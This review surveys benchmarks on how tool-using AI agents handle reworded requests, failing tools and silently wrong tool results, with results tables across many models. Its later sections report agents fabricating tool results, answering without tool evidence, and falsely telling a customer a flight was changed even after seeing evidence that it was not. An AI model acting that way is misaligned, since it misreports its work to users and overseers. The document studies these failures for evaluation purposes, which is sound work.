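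Whether a mismatched value is a mistake depends on the tool. Suppose the original query says "New York", the rephrased one says "NYC", and the model copies what it reads into a `city` field. If the grader accepts only "New York", the second call fails. A weather service that resolves both names to the same place would still return the same forecast, but a database that looks for the exact string "New York" would return nothing for "NYC", leaving the customer worse off.

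Strict grading can explain some of the loss, even though the same grader marks both versions. The benchmark's expected values often come straight from the original wording, so a model can pass by copying them. A paraphrase removes the string to copy. Copying therefore raises the clean score but not the perturbed one, and the gap between them overstates how often the model misunderstood the request. This makes 13–19% look more like an upper limit on misunderstanding in that test than an estimate of it.

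Testers could settle most of these cases by running the call and comparing its result with the expected one. τ-bench does roughly this when it compares the final database state with the expected state, which may be another reason why losses there are small. Testers who can't run the calls can instead list every acceptable value before the test, including values suggested by the wording of the paraphrases. If they add these values only after seeing the failures, they will be tempted to excuse too many of them.

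### Where the call first goes wrong

A wrong final result doesn't show which decision caused it. An incorrect argument may come from misreading the request or from choosing the wrong tool, whose arguments mean something else. *ToolRobustBench* tries to separate these cases. For every failed call, its scorer checks in a fixed order whether the model made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool, included the required arguments and gave them the right values. It then traces the visible error back to the earliest decision that could have produced it. Both steps use ordinary code, with no language model as judge.

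The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen-Plus, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Their average success rate was 0.979 under clean conditions and 0.773 when the benchmark altered the user's request. The scorer traced 89.9% of the failures on altered requests to choosing the wrong tool.

A small experiment supports the diagnosis. On 30 of these tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 both with and without extra instructions to reason step by step about its arguments, as one would expect if the trouble began before the model got to the arguments. But 30 tasks is a small sample, and reasoning instructions can fail for other reasons. In a wider check on a sample of failures, correcting only the decision that the scorer marked as the cause would have fixed 81% of the failures on altered requests.

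This seems to contradict Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, who found the errors in parameter values, but the difference most likely comes from the tools each test offers. *ToolRobustBench* gives each model 16 tools, some of them similar, like the two travel tools, and deliberately attributes wrong arguments to the choice of the wrong tool where possible. With only one or two tools to choose from, a model is unlikely to make a mistake before it fills in the arguments. Operators with many similar tools should probably worry more about tool selection, and those with a few distinct tools more about parameter values.

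The figure of 0.773 is not a measure of rewording, however. The benchmark's altered requests come in four types, and only one is a paraphrase that restyles the request or scatters its constraints. The others leave details vague, add a distracting second topic or introduce a contradiction. Distraction did the most damage of the four. Each type has a light, a medium and a heavy version, and the scores for three of the models show how much depends on this:

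| Model | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.510 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.885 | 0.552 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.839 | 0.557 |

The light scores show that mild rewording caused at most a few failures. Each score covers 192 requests, 48 of each of the four types, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed five. Even if all five were paraphrases, it got 43 of the 48 paraphrases right. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro got at least 46 right. The heavy scores don't give a similar limit, because roughly half the requests failed and any of the four types could be responsible.

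The drop from 97% to 88% in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* needs the same caution, because the benchmark's strongest rewording could also change more than the wording of the request. Studies that report a large effect of "user noise" are mostly measuring more than a change in wording.

### Requests with something missing

"Move my Boston flight" leaves out the date, 21 May, that the original request gave, so it isn't a paraphrase, and the agent should ask which day the customer wants. An agent that simply picks the next available day has failed, even if that day is the 21st, because another customer making the same request could want a different date.

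Single-call tests can't reward a model for asking a clarifying question. In *ToolRobustBench*, the vague requests keep some clue from which the model can work out the intended value, and the contradictory ones have a designated main goal, so one call always counts as right. A model that replied with a question would get the same mark as one that did nothing, even though a careful human assistant would have asked that question for some of the contradictory requests.

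Testing whether an agent asks for a missing date requires a simulated customer who knows the date and reveals it only when asked. The scorer needs to check that the agent asked before booking, since a lucky guess could produce the same final booking. It should also count questions asked when the request is complete, or an agent that always asks will score best. The agent doesn't need to ask about every missing detail. If the customer leaves out the booking code but the agent can find the reservation from their profile, it should look there first. It can't look up the date of the new flight, because the customer hasn't yet told the airline which date they want.

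## What do agents do when a tool visibly fails?

Agents mostly call the same tool again or try another one, and they rarely work out what kind of fault occurred. How much this hurts their performance depends on whether the fault has a workaround. Published tests differ in whether they allow one, so their headline scores are hard to compare.

### How a tester breaks a tool

A fault injector is software that sits between an agent and its tools, appearing to the agent as the tool server and to the server as the agent. Iannillo and colleagues' MCP-Injector reads each call, determines whether to inject a fault, carries out the chosen action, and logs it. It can return an error without contacting the real tool, delay a call for 30 seconds, never answer, or let the tool run and then alter the result. It can also pass everything through unchanged, so testers can check that the injector itself causes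 no problems.

*Bench2Robust* includes six kinds of visible failure: a timeout, a rate limit, a server error, refused credentials, a malformed response and a changed schema. The tool never runs in any of them, so they don't include calls that take effect and then time out. After such a call, an agent should check the outcome before it retries. *UndoBench* (2026) covers this case by placing faults at different points relative to when a tool changes an outside system.

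*Bench2Robust* also tests temporary and permanent tool failures separately. Random faults affect 40% of calls but never hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so an agent that keeps retrying will get through. The tester can also block a tool for the whole run, in which case the agent can succeed only by finding a way to do the task without it.

### The right response depends on the fault

| What comes back | Sensible response |
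|---|---|
| Timeout or no reply | Check whether the action went through, then try again once or twice |
| Rate limit | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| Rejected argument | Correct the call |
| Refused access | Renew the credentials if a tool allows it, otherwise switch tool or report the problem |
| Server error | Retry once or twice, then switch tool |
| Malformed output | Repeat the call, and switch tool if the output is still unusable |

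If a tool never replies, the model can't respond to the failure until the scaffold times out the call, so the time limit matters as much as the model's judgement.

One task in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows why the details of an error matter. A nightly data transfer fails with error 401 because an access token has expired. Repeating the call with the old token will keep failing, but the error message includes the route for refreshing it, so an agent that uses that route needs only one extra step.

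When nothing works, the agent should stop and say so. *APIFlow-Bench* gives agents a `report_blocked` action for this. A run that ends with it gets no credit in the main ranking, but the benchmark records it separately from a made-up answer. If both were recorded the same way, guessing could not hurt an agent's results.

### When every tool stays broken

Iannillo and colleagues ran the largest experiment on faults drawn from real reports. They collected issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and filtered them to 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o classified each thread by type of failure and how long the fault lasted. Two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand as a check, and agreement was high.

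About a quarter of the threads described a usable failure. Of these failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent and 0.75% were transient. Explicit errors accounted for 71.2%, wrong or malformed results without an error message for 19.1%, and delays and hangs for 9.7%. The injector draws its faults in these proportions. Since people mostly report lasting faults, this mix is probably harsher than what occurs in daily use.

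The experiment used 25 tasks, each with one server offering several tools. Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted every task in three scaffolds, three times under each of three conditions: no injector, an injector that passed everything through, and an injector that introduced faults. This gave 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini graded each finished run five times, and the median grade became the run's score. Runs that crashed or ran out of time scored zero.

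The average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10 when the injector passed everything through and 3.23 when it injected faults, a drop of 60%. Of the 450 runs with faults, 420 still ended in some kind of answer. Among the runs that finished both with and without faults, the score dropped by 57%, so worse answers, rather than crashes, explain nearly all of the overall drop.

The way the injector applied faults limits what this drop shows. It drew a fault at the first tool call of a run and applied it to every tool on the server. If the fault was permanent, it also hit every later call. About two thirds of draws produced a permanent error message, which left the agent with no working tool to switch to. The agent could at best report the problem, and the judge gave such reports almost no credit. In a Google Maps task, the agent explained that it couldn't query the search tool and offered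 a different approach, but it scored 0 on every measure. The 60% figure therefore mostly reflects the effect of a total outage and is much less informative about how well agents recover when recovery is possible.

Runs with at least one fault averaged 2.72, and further faults made no clear difference to the score, as one would expect if the first fault had already cut off the data. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment can't show whether agents cope with faults that a retry would clear.

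### Runs without faults and answers without tools

No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs that should have had faults. In 26 of these, the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never became active. In the other 29, the agent made no tool call, so no fault could fire. The drop is 60% with all 55 runs included and 67% without them.

An agent that ignores its tools can look robust. In one unit-conversion task, gpt-oss-120B did every conversion from memory, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Iannillo and colleagues counted 27 such runs under faults, with plausible answers that no tool evidence supported. The same rule picked out 21 runs when no faults were injected, so faults were not the main cause.

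Answering without a working tool may be harmless for unit conversions. But the model can't know the details of a flight booking or a current price without the tool, and a customer can't tell from the answer that the model guessed. The judge's score for task fulfilment fell by 58% under faults, and by 63% when Iannillo and colleagues counted fulfilment only in runs with reasonable tool use.

### Retry, switch or give up

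Agents behaved quite differently after a failed call depending on which of the three scaffolds they used. The table shows what the agent did next, as a share of 1,302 failed calls, and the average number of faults per run.

| Scaffold | Same tool again | Another tool | No more tool calls | Faults per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 21% | 68% | 11% | 8.6 |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% | 2.3 |
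| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% | 1.8 |

In every round, the planner scaffold prompts the model for a list of tool calls and an explicit decision on whether to continue. The other two scaffolds end the run as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call, even if the task is unfinished.

LangChain's score fell the least. The planner's fell by 0.93 points more, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero, and the OpenAI kit's fell by 0.84 points more, with an interval that includes zero. The planner also made far more calls and so met more faults. Iannillo and colleagues call the difference between scaffolds suggestive, which seems right.

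The reasoning that gpt-oss-120B wrote in the planner scaffold shows why so many calls achieved nothing. After an error, the model typically wrote that its parameter format might be wrong, then tried a small variation or a related tool. It did not distinguish permanent errors from temporary ones in any of the examined traces. In a car-price task under LangChain, it wrote that all three tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it kept retrying until it ran out of turns. Across all scaffolds, 38 runs called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12 retries.

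### The comparison of model sizes

The 120B model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the 20B model, which fits the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The estimated difference in that share was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a sizeable advantage. In most of the runs, the server refused every call and no model could have got the data, so those runs couldn't show whether the larger model recovers better.

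The 120B model also finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. But it finished fewer without faults too (96.9% compared with 99.1%), and 18 of its 20 unfinished runs under faults hit the 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on the same desktop computer, where the larger one may have been slower. When the 120B model finished, its answers scored somewhat higher, 3.68 compared with 3.26. This is weak evidence about model size in general, because it covers only two models from one family under heavy outages.

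### When a way around the fault exists

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) made sure that every task could still be solved after they added a hazard to its tools. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks in areas such as shopping, health and personal finance, most of them with four tools. Each task begins with working tools and one correct answer. A language model then rewrites the tools to include one of five hazards, and software runs both the original path and a recovery path to confirm that they lead to the same answer. Human reviewers also checked the tasks.

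The last column of the table averages the accuracy of the twelve models in the main test.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | A way out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Fields, types or units differ from the documentation | Work out what the new result means | 0.42 |
| Invocation error | Arguments get lost or altered on the way to the tool | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 0.26 |
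| Execution failure | The tool times out, loses its connection or crashes | Retry, or use another tool | 0.33 |
| Output drift | The value arrives nested, renamed or with added units | Extract the value | 0.58 |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools give incomplete or inconsistent results | Check and reconcile them | 0.32 |

Execution failures are the most visible of the five types, yet agents solved only a third of the tasks that involved them.

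Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, had the highest overall accuracy, at 0.513. GPT-5.4 reached 0.453, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.425, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.410 and GPT-4o 0.359. Kimi K2.6 came last with 0.212.

These scores are not robustness ratios, because Tian and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the twelve models on the full benchmark. When they ran five models on 200 of the tasks with clean tools, accuracy was about 35 to 50 points higher than with the hazards, which is good evidence that the hazards cause much of the failure. But this result doesn't show whether Kimi K2.6 recovers badly or would have struggled with these tasks anyway, for instance because of the strict answer format.

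Immediately after the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. Fewer than 12% of runs ended at that point. Agents in the planner scaffold mostly switched instead, but the instructions explain at least some of this difference. The ToolBench-X prompt told agents to retry a failed tool or use another one, allowed one retry per tool, and offered no action for reporting a problem.

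Agents that retried often were not consistently more or less accurate. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o both had high retry rates but very different accuracy. By a rough classification based on the number of calls, 58% of Doubao's failed runs stopped too early, while 73% of GPT-4o's kept calling tools without making progress. Tian and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is diagnosing faults. Consistent with this, a short hint about the fault helped far more than extra rounds did.

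### Tools that fail by chance

Suppose transient faults make each tool call fail 10% of the time, independently of the others. A task with ten calls will then meet at least one failure 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the agent retries each failed call once, all ten calls will succeed 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Faults at this rate should therefore lower an agent's success rate only a little if it has enough steps to spare for retries.

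*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected tool calls at random with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. Even the lower rate noticeably reduced agents' performance at every task length and difficulty.

Ao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *ResiliBench*, tested whether better instructions help when tools fail with set probabilities. Their 5,040 tasks draw on 30 APIs. Because they knew the probabilities, they could calculate the workflow most likely to succeed, using a Markov decision process (a standard way to choose steps when outcomes are uncertain). Agents given this workflow succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.3% for agents given a deliberately flawed workflow and 50.8% for agents prompted to reason step by step.

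Even a flawed plan helped slightly more than general advice to think. Some of the failures under the best workflow were probably unavoidable for any agent, since bad luck can make even that workflow fail. Operators would also find that workflow hard to copy, because it depends on knowing how often each tool fails.

### Finding a longer way round

Switching tools is harder when the agent first has to find the alternative. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. The agent never sees the whole library, so it searches by describing the information it has or wants, then calls the tools that the search returns. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

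The benchmark blocks a route by replacing a needed tool with one that returns an error, silently returns a wrong value, or does something similar but not identical. It always leaves at least one complete route open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks when no routes were blocked, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.36% when that remaining route was the longest one.

The last figure reflects both the difficulty of noticing the block and the difficulty of then completing a longer task. Even when nothing was blocked, accuracy fell as the shortest solution got longer. A comparison with unblocked tasks of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from recovery.

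When a tool returned an explicit error, agents never made the mistake of using the error message as a value in a later call. But they often went on to search for tools that needed the missing result, as if the call had worked. For example, if `get_refund_status` fails, searching for tools that take a refund status as input doesn't help, because the agent has no status to give them.

In 71.1% of the wrong turns that Liu and colleagues examined in failed runs with blocks, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward, but it tended to choose from its most recent search results instead. Telling agents to continue whenever they stopped with a wrong answer added less than five percentage points for most models.

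The models also failed in different ways. When GPT-5.4 failed a run with blocks, it usually reported that it couldn't determine the answer (80.6%), although the prompt stated that every task was solvable. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B mostly gave a wrong value (65.9% and 71.7%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly kept searching without result (85.1%). All of these failures score zero for accuracy, but an operator would much rather have an agent report that it couldn't determine the answer than give a confident wrong one.

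### When the working tool changes during a session

In a long session, an agent can come to rely on a tool that later stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested this with a scheduling agent that had three groups of five tools, all for finding a meeting time. Only one group worked at any moment, and the others returned a bare failure every time. The working group changed without notice after request 15. After request 40, each session split into three versions: the second group kept working, the first group worked again, or the third group worked for the first time.

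The table gives the share of the next 25 requests that each model completed, averaged over 16 sessions.

| Model | Same group | First group again | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it needed a group that had never worked before. In a smaller test with six sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of such requests. GPT-5.5 achieved its high completion rate mainly by calling several groups for each request, and only about a quarter of its calls went to the working group.

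In one session, MiMo-V2.5 made eight calls to the two older groups, never tried the third, and drafted an email saying no times were available, because it took the failures to mean the calendar was full. A clearer error message might prevent that mistake, but it did little to make other models switch groups. When Ye replaced the bare failure with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro sent about the same share of calls to the group that worked as before. That test had only five sessions for one model and four for the other.

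These two did better with an explicit instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and switch to another group as soon as it failed. Ye's main score is the chance that calls picked at random, one from each period after a change, all went to the working group. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the scores of MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely changed. The instruction suits this test unusually well because a single failure here always means the whole group is down. With ordinary transient faults, the same rule would make an agent abandon a good tool after one timeout.

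## What do agents do when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer?

Agents often use the wrong answer. A silent failure like this comes with no error code to prompt a retry or a switch to another tool, so the agent has to notice for itself that a well-formed result can't be right, and then act on that suspicion.

### How one wrong value reaches the final action

Suppose a customer is flying to Boston on 16 May and back on 20 May, and asks the airline's agent to move the return flight one day later. The lookup tool gives the return date as 12 May but gets the rest of the booking right.

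| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the reservation | Out 16 May, back 12 May |
| 2 | Adds a day and searches for flights on 13 May | A correct list of flights on 13 May |
| 3 | Asks the customer to confirm 13 May | "Yes" |
| 4 | Updates the booking | Success |

Only step 1 contains a fault. Every later result is correct for the input the tool received, so the run looks normal from step 2 onwards, even though the trip now ends three days before it begins. A careful customer would catch this at step 3, but many agents run with nobody to confirm their work.

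The agent could also have caught the mistake at step 1, because the return flight was dated before the outbound flight. If the lookup had returned 19 May, the result would have contained no clue, and the agent could have found the mistake only by checking another source.

### Noticing the error is not enough

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with tools that ran normally but returned altered content. In one test, agents received 300 arithmetic problems and a code executor. Software altered every number the executor printed, multiplying or dividing it by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems. On average, agents gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of runs.

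Weak arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the same models got 85.3% of their answers right without any tool. On problems that a model could solve alone, it still adopted the altered number 33.5% of the time. That rate varied by model, from 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano to 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4.7% for Muse Glimmer.

Many agents seem to have noticed a problem. Nearly every model called the executor more often when its output was wrong, but running the code again couldn't help because the software altered that output too. A repeated wrong result may have looked like confirmation. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of those runs and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. Yet across the code test and a similar one with web search, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted altered content included a warning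 to the user.

Six of the models also received the same wrong numbers from the user instead of from a tool. They adopted the user's numbers in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the executor. The two set-ups also differed in the available tools and the form of interaction, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

A tool that returns misleading results can be worse than no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the agent loop the same and varied only what the tool returned. In a small pilot with school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when it returned misleading results. The drop from 52% to 14% shows that the agent would have done better by ignoring the misleading calculator. However, the pilot tested only one small model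 from 2024, and the misleading output was constant.

### Four kinds of fault in ToolMaze

A tester can only measure recovery on tasks where the agent has some way to deal with the wrong value. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built for this purpose.

Zhu and colleagues built the solution to each task before the request. A language model first chose tools from a set of 270 simulated ones and joined them into a graph, in which each node is a tool call and each arrow shows one call's output feeding into the next. Software then listed every valid route through the graph, and a language model wrote a user request to match. Another model had to work out the graph's dependencies from the request alone, and they kept the task only if that model succeeded.

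The 400 tasks come in four levels of 100. Level 1 tasks have one fixed sequence of tool calls. At level 2, the agent can replace one step with another tool or a short series of tools. At level 3, it can replace one chain of tools with a different chain. Level 4 tasks combine several such choices and have an average of six valid routes.

Each task appears once without a fault and once with each of four faults, giving 2,000 instances. The fault affects only whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first. The agent therefore can't avoid the fault by chance, but it can still complete the task with another tool if the task has alternative tools.

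| Fault | Example | Way out | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | Error 503 on the first call | Call again | 81.44% |
| Explicit, permanent | Error 404 on every call | Take another route, or stop and report if there is none | 38.12% |
| Silent, transient | A negative price on the first call | Call again | 27.69% |
| Silent, permanent | A negative price on every call | Take another route, or stop and report if there is none | 17.58% |

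The averages cover nine models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models. Every model's prompt warned that tools might fail.

Making a fault silent lowered recovery by 53.75 points for transient faults and 20.54 points for permanent ones, or 37.15 points on average. The transient comparison is more informative because a single retry fixes the fault whether or not the tool reports an error, so nearly all of the difference must come from agents not noticing the problem or not acting on it. For permanent faults, recovery was already poor when the tool reported an error, so it had less room to fall.

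These silent faults weren't subtle, either. Zhu and colleagues required that common sense or basic logic be enough to detect each one without any outside check. Their examples include a confirmed booking with no booking number, a total of ten items next to a list of two, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. A price that was 5% too high would presumably get past agents far more often. (A language model wrote the wrong values, so some may be harder to spot than the rule intended.)

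In one published case study, an agent put a corrupted cryptocurrency price directly into its portfolio calculations. In another, an agent passed a bad sensor reading to the tool that adjusts a room's temperature. In a third, the agent recognised that the data was corrupt and would stay corrupt, but still called the next tool.

### What a warning changed

Zhu and colleagues tested the faults with two prompts. In both, they told agents to take every fact from a tool call and never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge. This is sensible when tools work, but an agent following it strictly could take it as an instruction to trust tools even when they fail.

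The warning prompt added that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools might work. It told the agent to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and report any step it couldn't complete. The table shows recovery rates for silent faults, in per cent.

| Model | Transient, standard prompt | Transient, with warning | Permanent, standard prompt | Permanent, with warning |
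|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 30.0 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9.0 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 18.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 12.1 |

The five models perform almost equally badly with the standard prompt, but their results diverge when the prompt includes the warning. Gemini could evidently detect many of these faults all along but didn't check for them without the warning. MiniMax-M2.7's small drop on transient faults is about six runs in 400, which could easily be chance.

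Some of the gain comes from the instruction about stopping. On level 1 tasks with a permanent silent fault, where the right outcome is to stop and report, Gemini's success rate rose from 5% to 54%. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so their results don't show whether it would hurt performance when every tool works.

This warning describes the same signs that the injected faults show, so an operator whose tools fail in subtler ways should expect a warning to help less. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results through further tool use, adoption of wrong code output fell only from 40.2% to 30.4%. Half of their altered numbers kept the correct sign, which left the agent fewer clues, and rerunning the code returned altered numbers again.

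### Right data for the wrong question

An accurate result can still mislead an agent if it answers a different question from the one the agent asked. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, produced such results by changing one argument in the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. For example, the agent might ask about London and the software would send the request for Manchester. The new argument fitted the schema, so no check rejected it, and the agent could detect the change only by noticing that the result didn't fit its task.

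Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger increase is probably closer to the effect of a wrong value that reaches the agent, but it is a weaker comparison because the pairs were selected based on what happened in the altered run.

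The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones. In 157 of those cases, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of the 157, the agent's own arguments were correct, but it failed to notice that the tool had returned a result for a different query.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the scoring method. Gurram's scorer recomputed the correct tool results and checked both the calls and the final answer against them. A panel of three language-model judges scoring the same pairs found an increase of only 2.5 points. The judges compared answers with the benchmark's stored references, which described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the correct temperature.

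### Invented results can look like robustness

Error rates rose for five of Gurram's seven models by between 24.6 points (GPT-4.1 mini) and 36.0 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo), with o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 nano in between. GPT-4o mini's error rate rose by only 2.9 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.6, but these small increases don't show that either model is robust. Gemini executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt, and about 95% of its answers were wrong with or without the change.

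The scaffold was partly the cause. Gemini tended to write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The scaffold prioritized the final answer and ended the run before making the call, so the user received a result that Gemini had made up. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram had credited the model with rejecting 95% of the bad arguments.

At least 38.5% of Gemini's altered runs contained fabricated tool results of this sort. The share was 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B and zero for GPT-4o. These rates reflect the scaffold as much as the models. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this scaffold and in 93.5% when it used its native tool-call format.

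### When the agent should believe the tool

Agents can also err by distrusting a tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from what the model was likely to remember. The correct behaviour was to report the tool's value. The other 250 tasks needed no tool.

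Most of the 19 models rarely ignored the result of a tool they had called. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 0.67% of tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.41% and GPT-5.4 mini in 5.48%. Only Llama-3.1-70B (11.17%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.43%) had higher rates. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B more often failed by not calling the tool at all. Even Grok 4.3, which had the best overall score, skipped the tool in 11.80% of the tasks.

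Agents ignored tool results most often in finance. Soni suggests that models remember plausible figures for share prices and company values, which compete with the tool's figures. But current share prices normally differ from remembered ones, and the tool is there to provide current data.

Soni's tests and those of Yang and colleagues both included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Soni's tests, each model ignored tool results in about 5% of tasks or fewer, which counts as good behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' tests, each adopted about 48% of the altered numbers from the code executor, which counts as bad behaviour. A general tendency to believe tools would produce both results. A test of silent failures therefore needs a companion test in which the tool returns a surprising but correct value. Otherwise, an agent could score well by distrusting every tool result.

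### Did the agent have a chance to know?

Whether an agent is to blame for accepting a wrong value depends on the information available to it at the time. In the example from He and colleagues, a customer asks the agent to change a flight reservation. The injected fault blocks the update, but the tool still returns `status: success`. If the agent looks up the reservation again, the lookup will return the old flight.

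In one run, the agent falsely tells the customer that the flight has been changed before checking the reservation. In another, it checks first, sees that the reservation still lists the old flight, and makes the same claim anyway. A scorer that checks the agent's statement would give both runs the same score, but the agent ignored evidence only in the second.

He and colleagues call an observation valid counterevidence if it meets five conditions. Its source must be at least as authoritative as the faulty result, it must concern the same entity and the same state or request, the fault must not have altered it, and it must be enough to contradict the false statement when combined with what the agent already knows. A lookup made after the failed update qualifies, but an earlier one doesn't, because the old flight was still supposed to be there.

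They then compare two moments in each run:

```
T_E = step at which valid counterevidence is complete in the agent's context
T_S = first step after the fault at which the agent uses the affected fact

T_E < T_S        the evidence arrived in time
T_S < T_E < ∞    the evidence arrived too late
T_E = ∞          the evidence never arrived
```

An agent uses the fact when it sends a message or makes a tool call whose content depends on the fact or on a value calculated from it. A lookup made only to check the fact doesn't count.

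The full experiment has 1,191 runs with faults of four kinds. The main analysis takes one run per model and case, and 141 of its runs have the flight-change fault. The models were DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In 101 of the 141 runs, the agent treated the false report of success as true in a message or action.

| When the counterevidence arrived | Runs | Adopted the false report |
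|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the runs that adopted the fault, 44 eventually contained counterevidence, but only 17 had it in time. The adoption rate of 72% (101 of 141) is a fair summary of how often the false report misled the agent, but a much weaker measure of how often the agent ignored evidence. The relevant figure for that is 17 of 57, or 30%.

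GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, and it adopted the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the report in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing that the booking was unchanged, so its error was failing to check rather than ignoring evidence. How serious that is depends on the stakes. An extra lookup is worthwhile when a passenger could otherwise be left without a seat, but an agent that verified every successful call would be slow and expensive.

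The table alone can't prove that timely evidence prevents the mistake, because agents that check may also be more careful in other ways. A paired experiment by He and colleagues provides stronger evidence. When they removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and none of the 18 did so in time. The number of runs in which agents adopted the wrong answer rose from 76 to 115.

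Another of their faults moves the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight, much like the 12 May example. The result that contains the wrong date also contains the outbound date, so the agents had the information they needed to reject it. All 149 evaluable runs in the main analysis used the wrong date.

### What a test must record

A log of the fault and the final answer isn't enough to show that an agent ignored evidence. Before the runs, the tester has to decide which observations would refute the false value. During each run, the tester has to record when the fault reached the agent, when all the refuting observations were in its context, and when it first used the value. The tester should then calculate how often the agent ignored the evidence, counting only runs in which all of it arrived before the agent first used the value. If there are no such runs, as with DeepSeek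 V4 Pro's flight changes, the test can't show whether the agent ignores evidence.

By this standard, ToolMaze gives fairly strong grounds for criticizing its agents, because the signs of each silent fault are meant to be visible without outside checks. The grounds are weaker in one of Yang and colleagues' other tests, where agents repeated false claims from another model's summaries in 40.1% of runs. Those agents never received the source documents, and some of the papers were too new for any of the models to know.

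Finding the step at which an agent first relied on a false value is laborious, and automatic judges are still poor at it. He et al. compared several methods with human labels. A language model that read the run with the tool schemas and the airline's or shop's policy found the exact step in 34% of the relevant runs. With a description of the fault and its counterevidence, it found the step in 49%. It was better at judging whether the agent had adopted the value at all.

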